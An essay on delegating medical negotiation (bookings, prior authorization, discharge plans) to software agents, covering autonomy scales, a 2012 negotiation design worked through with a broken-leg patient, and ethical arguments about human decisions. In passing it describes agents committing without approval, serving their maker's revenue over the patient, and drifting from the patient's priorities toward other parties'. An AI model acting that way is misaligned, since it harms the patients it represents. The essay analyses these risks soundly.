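# How far consequential decisions should be delegated to autonomous software agents, with medical service negotiation as the main example

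## What it means to delegate a medical negotiation to software

Medical service negotiation is the bargaining among patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers over which care a patient gets, where and when, and who pays how much. Few patients would call it negotiation, because they mostly experience it as phone calls, forms and waiting. Software can now do much of this work, including committing to an agreement, and people disagree about how much of it to delegate.

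Suppose a seventy-year-old woman who lives alone on a third floor needs a new knee. Her surgeon wants to operate at a university hospital, where the next free slot is eleven weeks away. A smaller hospital could take her in three weeks. Her insurer would prefer that she go home the day after surgery and have a physiotherapist visit, because two weeks in a rehabilitation centre cost far more. The centre has one bed free next month and will hold it for her until Friday. She dreads the stairs, and she would like to walk at her daughter's wedding in the spring. No one involved can settle the plan alone, because each choice affects the others. She can use the free bed only if she has the earlier operation, and if the insurer refuses to cover it, she will have to pay for the bed herself.

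American insurers call their part of the negotiation prior authorization, in which they decide before treatment whether they will pay. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes this from claims review, in which the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay and how much. The timing matters greatly to the patient, who can still bargain over an operation if the insurer refuses beforehand but is left with a bill if it refuses afterwards.

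A program could do three different jobs in this case. It could advise, comparing the hospitals and estimating what each plan would cost her, and leave the decisions to her. It could pick the early slot and the rehabilitation bed, fill in the insurer's forms and wait for her approval. Or it could commit without approval: book the slot, accept the insurer's offer of home visits, give up the rehabilitation bed and send her a message. The plan might be the same each time, but if she does nothing, only the committed plan goes ahead. She may also see fewer options when approving a plan than when getting advice, because an adviser lays out both hospitals and an approval screen may show only one.

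### Agents, principals and delegation

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature, and the leading AI companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. For a medical negotiation, it is enough to define a software agent as a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and taking actions without step-by-step instructions. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, describe such a system as one that "acts, not merely informs". They give the hypothetical example of a patient with pelvic pain whose case goes to a network of agents, some for diagnosis and others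 for scheduling and insurance advice.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide or to commit, so a patient who only asks for advice has delegated nothing. An agent's user may not be its principal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another program. A patient who types a question into her insurer's chat window is therefore the user of an agent whose principal is the insurer. She may not realise this, and the agent may still be helpful and polite.

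### Scales of autonomy

Engineers ranked the ways of sharing a decision with a computer long before anyone considered using one to arrange surgery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface could steer undersea vehicles and mechanical arms, and produced a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces it in a later wording. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, tells them if asked at level 8, and decides whether to tell them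 at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Level 6 deserves more attention in medicine than its place in the middle of the scale suggests, because it treats silence as consent, and sick people often don't respond. If a patient on strong painkillers misses a two-hour veto window, the software proceeds as if they had agreed to the plan.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, with full automation as the implied goal, and argues that designers should seek high automation and high human control together. An earlier refinement split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split suits the knee case better than one number for the whole negotiation, because a patient might let an agent collect prices from twenty hospitals unsupervised but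 still want to accept the offer herself.

For AI agents, the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues is in current use. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user, and they name each level after the role left to that user:

- At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. Both sides plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
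- At level 3 the user is a **consultant**, whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise while it leads.
- At level 4 the user is an **approver**. The agent comes to her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- At level 5 the user is an **observer**, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

They argue that the level of autonomy is a design choice and does not follow from how capable the agent is. A very able agent can still ask before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly argues that the autonomy an organisation allows should depend on how much accountability it will accept for the result.

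The three jobs from the knee case fit the two scales only roughly, as the table shows. The collaborator and the consultant are hard to place because those roles describe shared planning without specifying who makes the final decision.

| What the software does | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Levels 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Decides subject to approval | Level 5 | Approver, for the actions that the agent flags |
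| Commits without approval | Levels 6 to 10 | Observer; also approver, for everything the agent does not flag |

The weak spot of level 4 is that the agent commits without approval on everything it does not class as consequential, and Feng and colleagues concede that telling which actions are consequential may be difficult. Products on the market draw the line in fairly simple ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, using public documentation and without testing the products. Feng helped write both works, so the index is not an independent endorsement of the scale, though *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has also adopted it. Chat assistants mostly sat at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser sat at levels 4 and 5, and those with approval steps stopped only for high-risk actions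 such as logging in and paying. An agent with that rule would stop before charging the patient's card twenty dollars, but it could well give up her rehabilitation bed without stopping, because giving up a bed involves no payment.

Besides the numbered scales, there are coarser terms for human oversight. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for complete autonomy, where the software completes its tasks without supervision as it works. None of these terms specifies which human they refer to. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical agents into assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous ones. These categories roughly match advising, deciding with approval and committing,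 but the person who approves is the clinician. In a negotiation, that person could be the patient, the surgeon or the insurer's reviewer, who all want different things.

### Agents that already book care

On 28 October 2026 Zocdoc, an American company that runs an online marketplace for medical appointments, opened its booking system to AI agents. Hughes (2026) reported in *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* that an agent must register with the company and have the patient's consent before it books or cancels. By December the service had reached Muse, a product of Meta. Pennic (2026) reported in *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse* that the service offers confirmed bookings with more than 200,000 providers and, for eligible insurance plans, checks the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts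 paying.

The consent rule seems to place these agents under "decide subject to approval", but that depends on what the patient consents to. She could agree to each appointment as it comes up, or agree once, in advance, to whatever the agent books. The second kind of consent is hard to distinguish from letting the agent commit.

Zocdoc's chief executive, Kharraz (2026), wrote in *will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that agent traffic on the site had doubled about every ten days since early September. Doctors and clinics owe Zocdoc a fee when it helps them reach and book a new patient, and Zocdoc can generate revenue for eligible partners that supply the agents. Kharraz thinks this aligns everyone's incentives. It probably does when the patient would otherwise get no appointment. But when a doctor who is not on Zocdoc would be better for the patient, a company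 that earns money from Zocdoc bookings has a reason not to have its agent find that doctor.

Hospitals are more cautious. One participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of agents in health care, said "we don't like autonomy here". The study concludes that such agents mostly provide tightly bounded assistance and leave judgement to people, even in paperwork, since a mistake in a permanent record can do harm years later. So delegation has gone furthest in the administrative work around care. The other parts of the knee case exist separately. According to KFF, clinicians use AI to prepare authorization requests, patients use it to write appeals against refusals, and insurers use it on the requests they receive.

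### What makes a decision consequential

A person cannot approve every action when an agent carries out a long chain of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people decide at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It would also relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A usable test for medical negotiation needs a little more than this, and depends mostly on four features.

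The obvious factor is severity, or how bad the result is if the choice is wrong. Reversibility can offset severity. An operation is permanent, but a mistaken booking can usually be fixed with a phone call. That option runs out with time, though, and a rehabilitation bed that the patient could reclaim on Thursday belongs to somebody else on Saturday. Effects on third parties also matter, and they are easy to miss when an agent works for one person. If the agent wins the bed for her, another patient goes without, and her insurer's other members share the cost.

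The last feature is conflict among values. Even with perfect forecasts, someone would still have to decide how much a safer staircase matters compared with an earlier operation. Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for such conflicts, which *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* traces to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's 1979 book *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Beneficence requires a clinician to act in the patient's best interests, and non-maleficence requires doing the patient no harm. Respect for autonomy means acting in line with preferences the patient has freely formed and expressed, and justice means acting fairly towards the wider population of patients. As *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* notes, these principles sometimes conflict, and then somebody has to balance them. In the knee case, the patient's wish for the bed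 may conflict with another patient's greater need for it, and the early slot may mean less pain now but a less practised surgical team.

Beauchamp and Childress kept non-maleficence separate from beneficence partly because they thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to benefit them. A program that gives benefits and harms equal weight departs from that view. Respect for autonomy also includes active duties, which *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* describes as disclosing information, checking that the patient understands it and helping her make her own decision, so a plan can match her wishes exactly and still fall short if nobody explained it to her.

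When a consequential decision goes wrong, asking who is responsible can mean asking about moral responsibility, accountability or legal liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit for what happened. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and face its consequences. Legal liability is what the law can make someone pay or put right. In The Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI*, a teaching case from a bioethics institute, an insurer's algorithm refuses follow-up imaging to a Mrs. Jones, and the employee she finally reaches on the phone cannot explain why. Accountability has failed at that point, whether or not anyone is to blame or legally liable.

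### The question in dispute

There are at least three views on how far a patient, hospital or insurer should let a software agent settle consequential matters of this kind once it can do so competently. One is that some decisions should stay with people however good the software becomes, because a person has to take responsibility for them. A second is that authority should go to whoever decides better, so keeping a human in charge when the agent is better harms patients' health and loses them money. A third is that delegation is acceptable under certain conditions, chiefly that people can understand, direct and stop the agent, and that it serves the party it represents rather than whoever pays its maker.

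## How one negotiating agent chose a treatment plan

In *Cooperative-Competitive Healthcare Service Negotiation*, Tao, Miao and Zhang (2012) designed software agents that put together treatment plans on behalf of patients and clinicians, using a method simple enough to check by hand. They illustrated the design with an example but did not run a trial on patients.

### Three ways to book a blood test

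A mother phones to book a Saturday morning blood test at ABC Lab. The nurse tells her the lab is closed on Saturdays, and the mother hangs up. Tao and colleagues call this position-based negotiation. Each side states what it wants without giving reasons, so they reach no deal if their positions don't match.

In interest-based negotiation, the two sides also discuss the reasons for their preferences. The nurse suggests XYZ Lab. The mother explains that she chose ABC because it has a numbing cream for children. The nurse tells her that XYZ started offering the same cream this year, so she books with XYZ. Rahwan (2004) had already studied this kind of bargaining among software agents in *Interest-based Negotiation in Multi-Agent Systems*.

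The newly proposed cooperative-competitive negotiation brings in more parties and lets them combine their services into one plan. Suppose the mother also needs a urine test. XYZ can give her that result at once but needs seven working days for the blood test. A third lab, Lab L, has the cream and needs only three working days for the blood test, but it doesn't do urine tests, so she books the blood test at Lab L and the urine test at XYZ. The labs cooperate because their services make up one plan, and they compete for the blood test, which Lab L wins by being faster. Nobody in the dialogue mentions that she now has to make two trips, which might matter more to her than getting the blood result four days sooner.

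Tao and colleagues think this suits healthcare because clinicians and patients usually both want the best treatment, whereas buyers and sellers have opposing interests on price. This view understates the conflict over hospital bills and leaves out insurers. The method came from commerce. *A Cooperative-Competitive Negotiation Model*, by Tao, Shen and colleagues, gives an example in which much the same procedure finds an educational game for a primary-school maths class. The price falls from $8,000 to $4,500 once the buyer uses its own hardware and a second supplier joins.

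### Services, scores and weights

Each agent holds a list of services and a set of rules for breaking them into smaller ones. In one example, a health screening consists of a blood test and an X-ray. Two labs offer the blood test and one offers the X-ray, so there are two complete plans. A service that an agent can't break down further is called an "atom service", and which services count as atoms varies between agents. A hospital that does everything in one building can treat the screening as a single service, while a clinic has to assemble it from services at other organisations.

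Every service has properties, such as cost, waiting time and facilities. A blood test might cost $210, give a result in seven days and come without anaesthetic. The agent gives each property a score from 0 (not preferred) to 10 (very much preferred), using a scale specific to the person it acts for. One person might give $200 a score of 10 and $400 a score of 7. A price of $10,000 might get a score of minus infinity, which rules the option out.

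The agent also has a weight for how important each property is. A preference function then combines the scores and weights into one number, usually by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Suppose one dentist charges $400 and offers nitrous oxide, and another charges $200 and doesn't. Tao and colleagues give sample scores of 7 for the $400 price and 10 for the $200 price, and 9 for offering the gas and 5 for not offering it. If price and gas each have a weight of one half, the more expensive dentist gets 8 and the cheaper one 7.5. With three quarters of the weight on price, the cheaper dentist scores higher, at 8.75 to 7.5.

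In a sum like this, a good score on one property can make up for a very bad score on another. Only a score of minus infinity cannot be offset, so it is the only firm protection the design gives a patient.

To find the best plan, the agent uses a version of AO*, a search method by Nilsson. It starts with the whole treatment and compares the ways of splitting it up, using estimates for the parts it hasn't examined yet. It marks the split with the highest score, breaks down one of its parts and replaces that part's estimate with real figures. If these are worse than estimated, it may switch to another split. It stops when the marked plan consists entirely of atom services. The estimates have to be optimistic, because an agent that underrates an option may never look at it. If they are far too optimistic, though, the search wastes time and in the worst case examines every possible plan.

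The agent's scoring is flawed because it adds up the scores of a plan's parts, which works for dollars but not for marks out of ten. Suppose the weights add up to one, and the agent estimates that an operation followed by recovery elsewhere is worth 9, against 8 for an all-in hospital package. It then finds that the operation and the recovery place score only 6 each. It should go back to the hospital package, but it adds 6 and 6 to get 12 and stays with the split plan. Tao and colleagues guarantee the best plan only if the estimated score of a service is at least the sum of its parts' scores, and a scale that stops at 10 will often break that condition. Scoring each complete plan once would avoid the problem.

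### Frank's broken leg

The patient in the main example is Frank, a 70-year-old retired professor who smokes, has type 2 diabetes and has broken his leg in a fall. Before the operation, he needs a blood glucose test because of his diabetes and a chest X-ray because he smokes. His doctor uses the hospital's agent to propose a plan. The example covers only two properties, cost and ward facilities, and compares plans in dollars, which hides a flaw in the scoring.

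| Plan | Chest X-ray | Blood test | Operation and recovery | Total | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 | $0 | $16,000 for the operation and five days in the hospital ward | $16,300 | TV, phone, Internet |
| Second | $300 | $0 | $6,000 for the operation, $3,000 for Healthcare Centre A | $9,300 | Phone |
| Third | $0 | $0 | $6,000 for the operation, $3,000 for an aged-care centre | $9,000 | TV, phone, Internet |

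The agent first proposes the hospital's standard package. Frank finds it too expensive and asks to recover at Healthcare Centre C, but the hospital doesn't work with Centre C and refuses. If they bargained only over positions, Frank would have to accept the $16,300 plan. Instead, the agent asks why he wants Centre C, learns that he wants it because it is cheap, and searches its known plans for the cheapest. This is an operation followed by recovery elsewhere, which it had estimated at $8,000. The actual price is $9,000, or $9,300 with the X-ray, still far below $16,300.

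Then other agents join in. Frank's family doctor's agent reports that Frank had a chest X-ray three days ago, which saves $300. A new aged-care centre offers a bed at the same price as Centre A, with a television and an Internet connection as well as a phone. Frank wants the Internet, so the negotiating agent chooses the new centre.

The last plan is $7,300 cheaper than the first, and $7,000 of that comes from the hospital's agent asking Frank one question. The agent already had Centre A on its list before it asked, so most of the saving has little to do with the agents pooling what they know. Tao and colleagues write that the agent made its first proposal "without any special preference", but that proposal happened to favour the hospital's own ward, and a patient who accepted it would never have heard of the cheaper plan. The prices may not be comparable, because the hospital's package covers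 five days and the example gives no length of stay for the $3,000 beds.

The design also handles false information poorly. When another agent reports a price or facility that conflicts with what the hospital's agent already has, the program keeps both versions as separate options for the same service, and the search picks the one with the higher score. If the aged-care centre's agent advertised an Internet connection that didn't exist, the search would choose the false report over a true one. The program adds new information only temporarily, but Frank may already be in the bed by the time some other mechanism, which the design doesn't specify, decides whether to keep it.

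*BABA-Bench* (2026) is a stricter benchmark for language-model agents that act as patient advocates, getting patients the care that a clinician has recommended. The agent must get every fact it uses from a party that can confirm it, and it needs the patient's permission before acting. In one case it has to obtain a walker for a patient covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, two American public insurance programmes, and it fails if it gets the walker by an invalid route.

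### Adding safety to the calculation

Tao and colleagues note that diabetes raises the risk of complications such as infection and poor wound healing. The hospital's agent takes some account of this, since the diabetes is the reason for the blood test. But it then considers only price and Internet access when choosing where the patient's wound will heal.

Where a patient recovers may well matter. *Factors Influencing Postoperative Inpatient Rehabilitation Requirement After Surgical Intervention*, a study of hip-fracture patients, cites earlier research in which patients discharged to a nursing or rehabilitation facility had worse outcomes, more infections and higher costs. This doesn't prove that the facilities cause harm, because hospitals probably send frailer patients there. The findings also may not apply to Frank, who may have broken his leg somewhere other than the hip. They are still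 a reason to check before moving a diabetic smoker out of hospital.

Suppose the agent also scored clinical safety. These are invented scores, which only serve to show the calculation. The hospital ward gets 4 for cost and 9 for safety, and the aged-care centre gets 9 for cost and 5 for safety. Let w be the weight on cost, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for safety. Each place gets one score as a whole:

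- Hospital ward: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- Aged-care centre: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w

The scores are equal when 9 − 5w = 5 + 4w, which gives w = 4/9, or about 0.44. The aged-care centre scores higher than the ward when w is above that value and lower when w is below it.

| Weight on cost (w) | Hospital ward | Aged-care centre | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 | Ward |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | Ward |
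| 4/9 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Aged-care centre |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.8 | Aged-care centre |

Giving cost and safety equal weight sends Frank to the aged-care centre, even though an equal split may look neutral. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) use the term "break-even weight" for the weight on cost at which the ward and the centre tie. It equals the ward's lead on safety (4 points) divided by the sum of that lead and the centre's lead on cost (5 points), or about 0.44.

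The scores can change the outcome as much as the weight can. If a nurse examined Frank's leg and cut the aged-care centre's safety score from 5 to 2, the break-even weight would rise to 7/12 and equal weights would keep him in the ward. If someone redrew the price scale so that the ward scored 1 for cost instead of 4, the centre would win whenever w was above 1/3. A clinician could also give a score of minus infinity to any place that can't monitor his blood glucose, which would rule it out however low its price.

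### Who sets the weight

In the 2012 design, each party has its own weights and scales, but Tao and colleagues omit the details of how to set them. In Frank's case, the hospital's agent searches using what he has told it about price and the Internet. Nobody asks him about infection, and he can't weight a property that isn't on the list, so whoever writes the list has at least as much influence as whoever sets the weights.

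Frank has a good claim to set w himself, since it is his leg and, in this example, apparently his money. But he would need to know what a point of safety means in practice, and it is debatable whether numbers can express what a patient values at all. His surgeon understands the risks better but works for the hospital that sells the $16,000 package. If an insurer paid the bill, it would save about $7,000 if w were high, but Frank would be the one with the infection. If nobody chooses w, the software will use whatever value its developer put in. This is plausible, since Boresta and colleagues note that people often choose such weights informally, in healthcare and in other kinds of scheduling, and then treat them as fixed.

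It would be sensible for clinicians to set the safety scores and rule out unsafe places, and for Frank to choose w. Only two plans are left, and the choice between them depends only on whether w is above or below 4/9, so he could just say whether the saving is worth the extra risk, without giving a number.

### Weights in language-model agents

The 2012 agents had weights that someone could read and change. Some later designs also state what each side wants. In *Fuzzy constraint-based agent negotiation framework for doctor-patient shared decision-making* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a doctor's agent and a patient's agent negotiate treatment under fuzzy constraints, which are requirements that a plan can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Many current agents run on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes these agents as coordinating through dialogue, whereas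 older agents used fixed protocols. A developer can still give such an agent a formula for trading price against safety. Without one, the agent has no written weights for that trade-off, and researchers have to infer them from its choices.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 13 of 17 models significantly preferred cheaper options in shopping experiments, with effects of 15 to 34 percentage points. Price mattered far more when the options had equal ratings. An agent that can see what ten hospitals charge, but not their infection rates, might also weigh price heavily.

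For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 American physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible options. They estimated from the choices how much weight the models and physicians gave to autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Eight models were about as close to the physicians' pooled weights as individual physicians were. The other four put 6 to 13 per cent of the weight on autonomy, against 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. The exact weights are uncertain, because when other physicians relabelled which options served which values, only half the models kept the same top value. The consistency of the answers is better established, since most models nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, even where the physicians were split. A hospital chain that used one model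 everywhere could therefore apply much the same weights to all its patients, whereas patients with different doctors would meet different priorities.

Stating a preference gives a patient only limited influence over what a model recommends. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a two-case pilot in which four models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. When the patient stated a preference, all four models acknowledged it every time, but their ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average.

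Some models' choices can depend more on the order of the options than on their content. Boresta and colleagues asked two language models, in the roles of patient, physician and operations manager, to choose between emergency-department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor-injuries unit. The smaller model picked the plan presented first in 85 to 90 per cent of comparisons. In 6 of 30 extra questions, it picked a plan with both longer waits and shorter opening hours, each time when that plan came first. The other model, three times the size, never made that mistake but still favoured the first option. Both models are small, and the strongest current ones may do better.

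In a separate experiment from the same work, three agents playing an intake worker, a clinician and a scheduler rated the importance of waiting time, overtime and idle time. At first, each gave its own concern more relative weight than the others did, in all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this clearly held in only 3 combinations and had reversed in 6. Simply averaging the scores kept the differences in order. If Frank's agent behaved like this, it could replace his priorities with the hospital's during a meeting.

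Direct instructions change some of this. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a short prompt strongly changed the weight a shopping agent put on price, but a product's position on the page still affected the choice. Another approach is to narrow the agent's job. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) presents CareConnect, an agent that books, changes and cancels appointments but may not give medical advice or diagnose. That limit is sensible for booking a blood test, but it is harder to apply to Frank because choosing his bed looks like a booking and could also affect how well his leg heals.

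## The case for keeping some decisions with people however good the software is

A developer could fix much of what went wrong in Frank's case by adding infection risk to the agent's list of properties or changing the weights. On the first of the three views about delegation, some decisions should stay with people even if a program would make them just as well or better.

### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

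The best-known statement of this view is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had earlier written ELIZA, a program that played the therapist in a patient's first interview. As Angus recounts in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as a solution to a limited problem. Many people took it for a general solution, which he thought was impossible because the meaning of everyday talk depends so much on context.

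Weizenbaum's prediction looks wrong now that language models can converse about almost anything, but his moral argument never depended on it. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can in principle automate, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on non-mathematical factors such as emotions. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. The philosopher James Moor, by contrast, asked whether the computer was competent.

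In Frank's case, comparing the ward with the aged-care centre is calculation once the weight is set, but setting the weight is a choice in Weizenbaum's sense.

Weizenbaum also feared that people would start treating moral questions as technical ones. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought a moral objection was not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

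His distinction doesn't make clear why a patient should mind if a program without compassion reaches the decision that a compassionate person would have reached. Later writers have tried to explain what would be wrong with this, using arguments about reasons, respect and relationships.

### Acting for the right reasons

The argument about reasons comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) offered two objections to these weapons that were meant to hold however good the technology became. The first is that software can't exercise moral judgement, because someone would have to reduce that judgement to a list of principles and nobody can. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replies that machine learning lets a program infer its own principles from many sample cases.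 Language models have since made that reply much stronger, because nobody wrote out rules for most of what they do.

The other objection holds up better. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins restate it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Adapted to medicine, it goes like this:

1. Whoever makes a morally serious decision about a patient should make it for the right reasons.
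2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Software has no such states.
4. Software should therefore not make these decisions, even when it picks the option that a good person would pick.

The first premise has some appeal. Purves and his co-authors discuss a sociopathic soldier who doesn't respond to moral reasons, and most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, even if they attacked only permitted targets. They would be similarly uneasy about a hospital discharge planner who didn't care what happened to her patients, however good her record. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) extends the worry to decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens, which would include who gets a scarce rehabilitation bed. The third premise is hard to check because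 researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in software.

The best reply is that outcomes matter more to patients than motives do. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical human soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but does so 5 per cent of the time. If discharge planning had the same error rates, a human planner would send 20 of every 100 patients to the wrong place and the software would send 5. It would be hard to justify the 15 additional errors to the patients affected on the grounds that the planner meant well. Purves and his co-authors accept that a big enough advantage of this kind could outweigh their objection, so the objection counts against delegation without ruling it out.

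People also act for bad reasons. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that soldiers don't necessarily behave ideally and defends some use of autonomous weapons on that basis. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks the original argument is unsound. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise it, admit that it "cuts both ways", because software that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either.

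That last point is weaker in healthcare than it looks. An insurance clerk might refuse a claim out of spite or to meet a quota. Replacing the clerk with a program removes the spite, but the program's owner can still build in the quota. The hospital's agent had no motives, but it first offered Frank the hospital's own expensive ward, which suited the hospital.

### Respect for the person refused

Skerker and colleagues think a different objection better explains why so many people find killing by machines repugnant. On their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can understand the value of human life. Software can't, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A soldier therefore can't pass the permission to kill on to a weapon.

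Patients haven't agreed to anything like this contract between soldiers, so a medical version needs a different starting point:

1. Anyone who refuses a patient care owes her a decision by someone who can grasp what the refusal means to her and answer for it.
2. Software can't do either.
3. Nobody can pass a duty on to something that is unable to bear it.
4. An insurer that leaves the refusal to software therefore wrongs her, even if the refusal is correct.

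*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience makes people spend time on decisions that carry moral weight, and that handing these decisions to a machine without feelings "seems like cheating". It adds that the people who run the machine can then avoid guilt and regret by blaming the program.

The second premise is somewhat doubtful. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. An insurer's agent could perhaps do the same by admitting a mistake and correcting it. But it would not risk losing a job or reputation, and that risk is part of what people usually want when they ask someone to answer for a decision.

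A more serious difficulty is that bureaucracies already decide impersonally. Mrs. Jones, in The Hastings Center's teaching case, reached a human being and still got no explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the process was meant to take five minutes instead of three hours. A person would still formally decide every claim, but a claimant could reasonably doubt that five minutes is long enough for anyone to grasp what losing the money would mean to her.

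This shows that a human signature isn't enough to satisfy the respect argument. It doesn't refute the argument, because the human bureaucracy may be wronging people too. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets a higher standard, under which clinicians need enough information and opportunity to understand a decision and to change or reverse it.

### A right to a human decision

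Some supporters of this view want a right to a human decision. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States have endorsed a version in which a person reviews important automated decisions and has the final say. Whether people have a moral claim to a human decision is a separate question from what the law provides.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, thinks people have no general claim to a human decision. He considers a case that is awkward for his position. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that a system should be judged by how well it works as a whole, and that human review could easily make it worse. People with money or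 education would probably appeal more often, and reviewers, who can't easily tell honest stories from false ones, would overturn some correct decisions too.

Huq's main example is sentencing in American federal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites research finding that probation officers made a risk-scoring tool's predictions less accurate when they overrode it.

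Huq is just as sceptical of the argument from dignity. A welfare applicant who goes before a hurried official has her failings examined by a powerful stranger who may simply dislike her, so she might find a machine less humiliating. Huq would prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

These doubts seriously weaken the case for a general right to a human decision, but they matter less for a narrower right. Huq discusses only decisions by the state, mostly predictions made in large numbers, and he agrees that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. An insurer's refusal to pay for a scan usually involves both a prediction about how likely the scan is to find something and an ethical judgement about whether that chance justifies the price.

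Huq's concession gives the first view only limited support, because he based it on what machines can do. He saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions effectively in the foreseeable future, but most of the models that Chandak and colleagues tested already weigh ethical values roughly as physicians do. Anyone who wants to reserve ethical decisions for people however good the software gets needs a different argument.

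The respect argument works best for refusals. A patient has little reason to care whether a person or a program approved payment, but if payment is refused, she has good reason to want a person who understands her case, can explain the decision and has the power to reverse it. Huq considers a right limited to bad outcomes and objects that wrongly reversing a refusal also does harm, since the money could have gone to someone in greater need. That harm is real, and its size depends on how often the reviewers are right.

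### Deciding together as part of care

The arguments so far concern the decider. There is also an argument about what happens between a patient and the people looking after her:

1. Part of what makes care good is that the patient and those caring for her work out together what to do.
2. If software settles the matter for them, they no longer do this, even if the plan is equally good.
3. Delegating such a decision therefore takes away part of the care itself.

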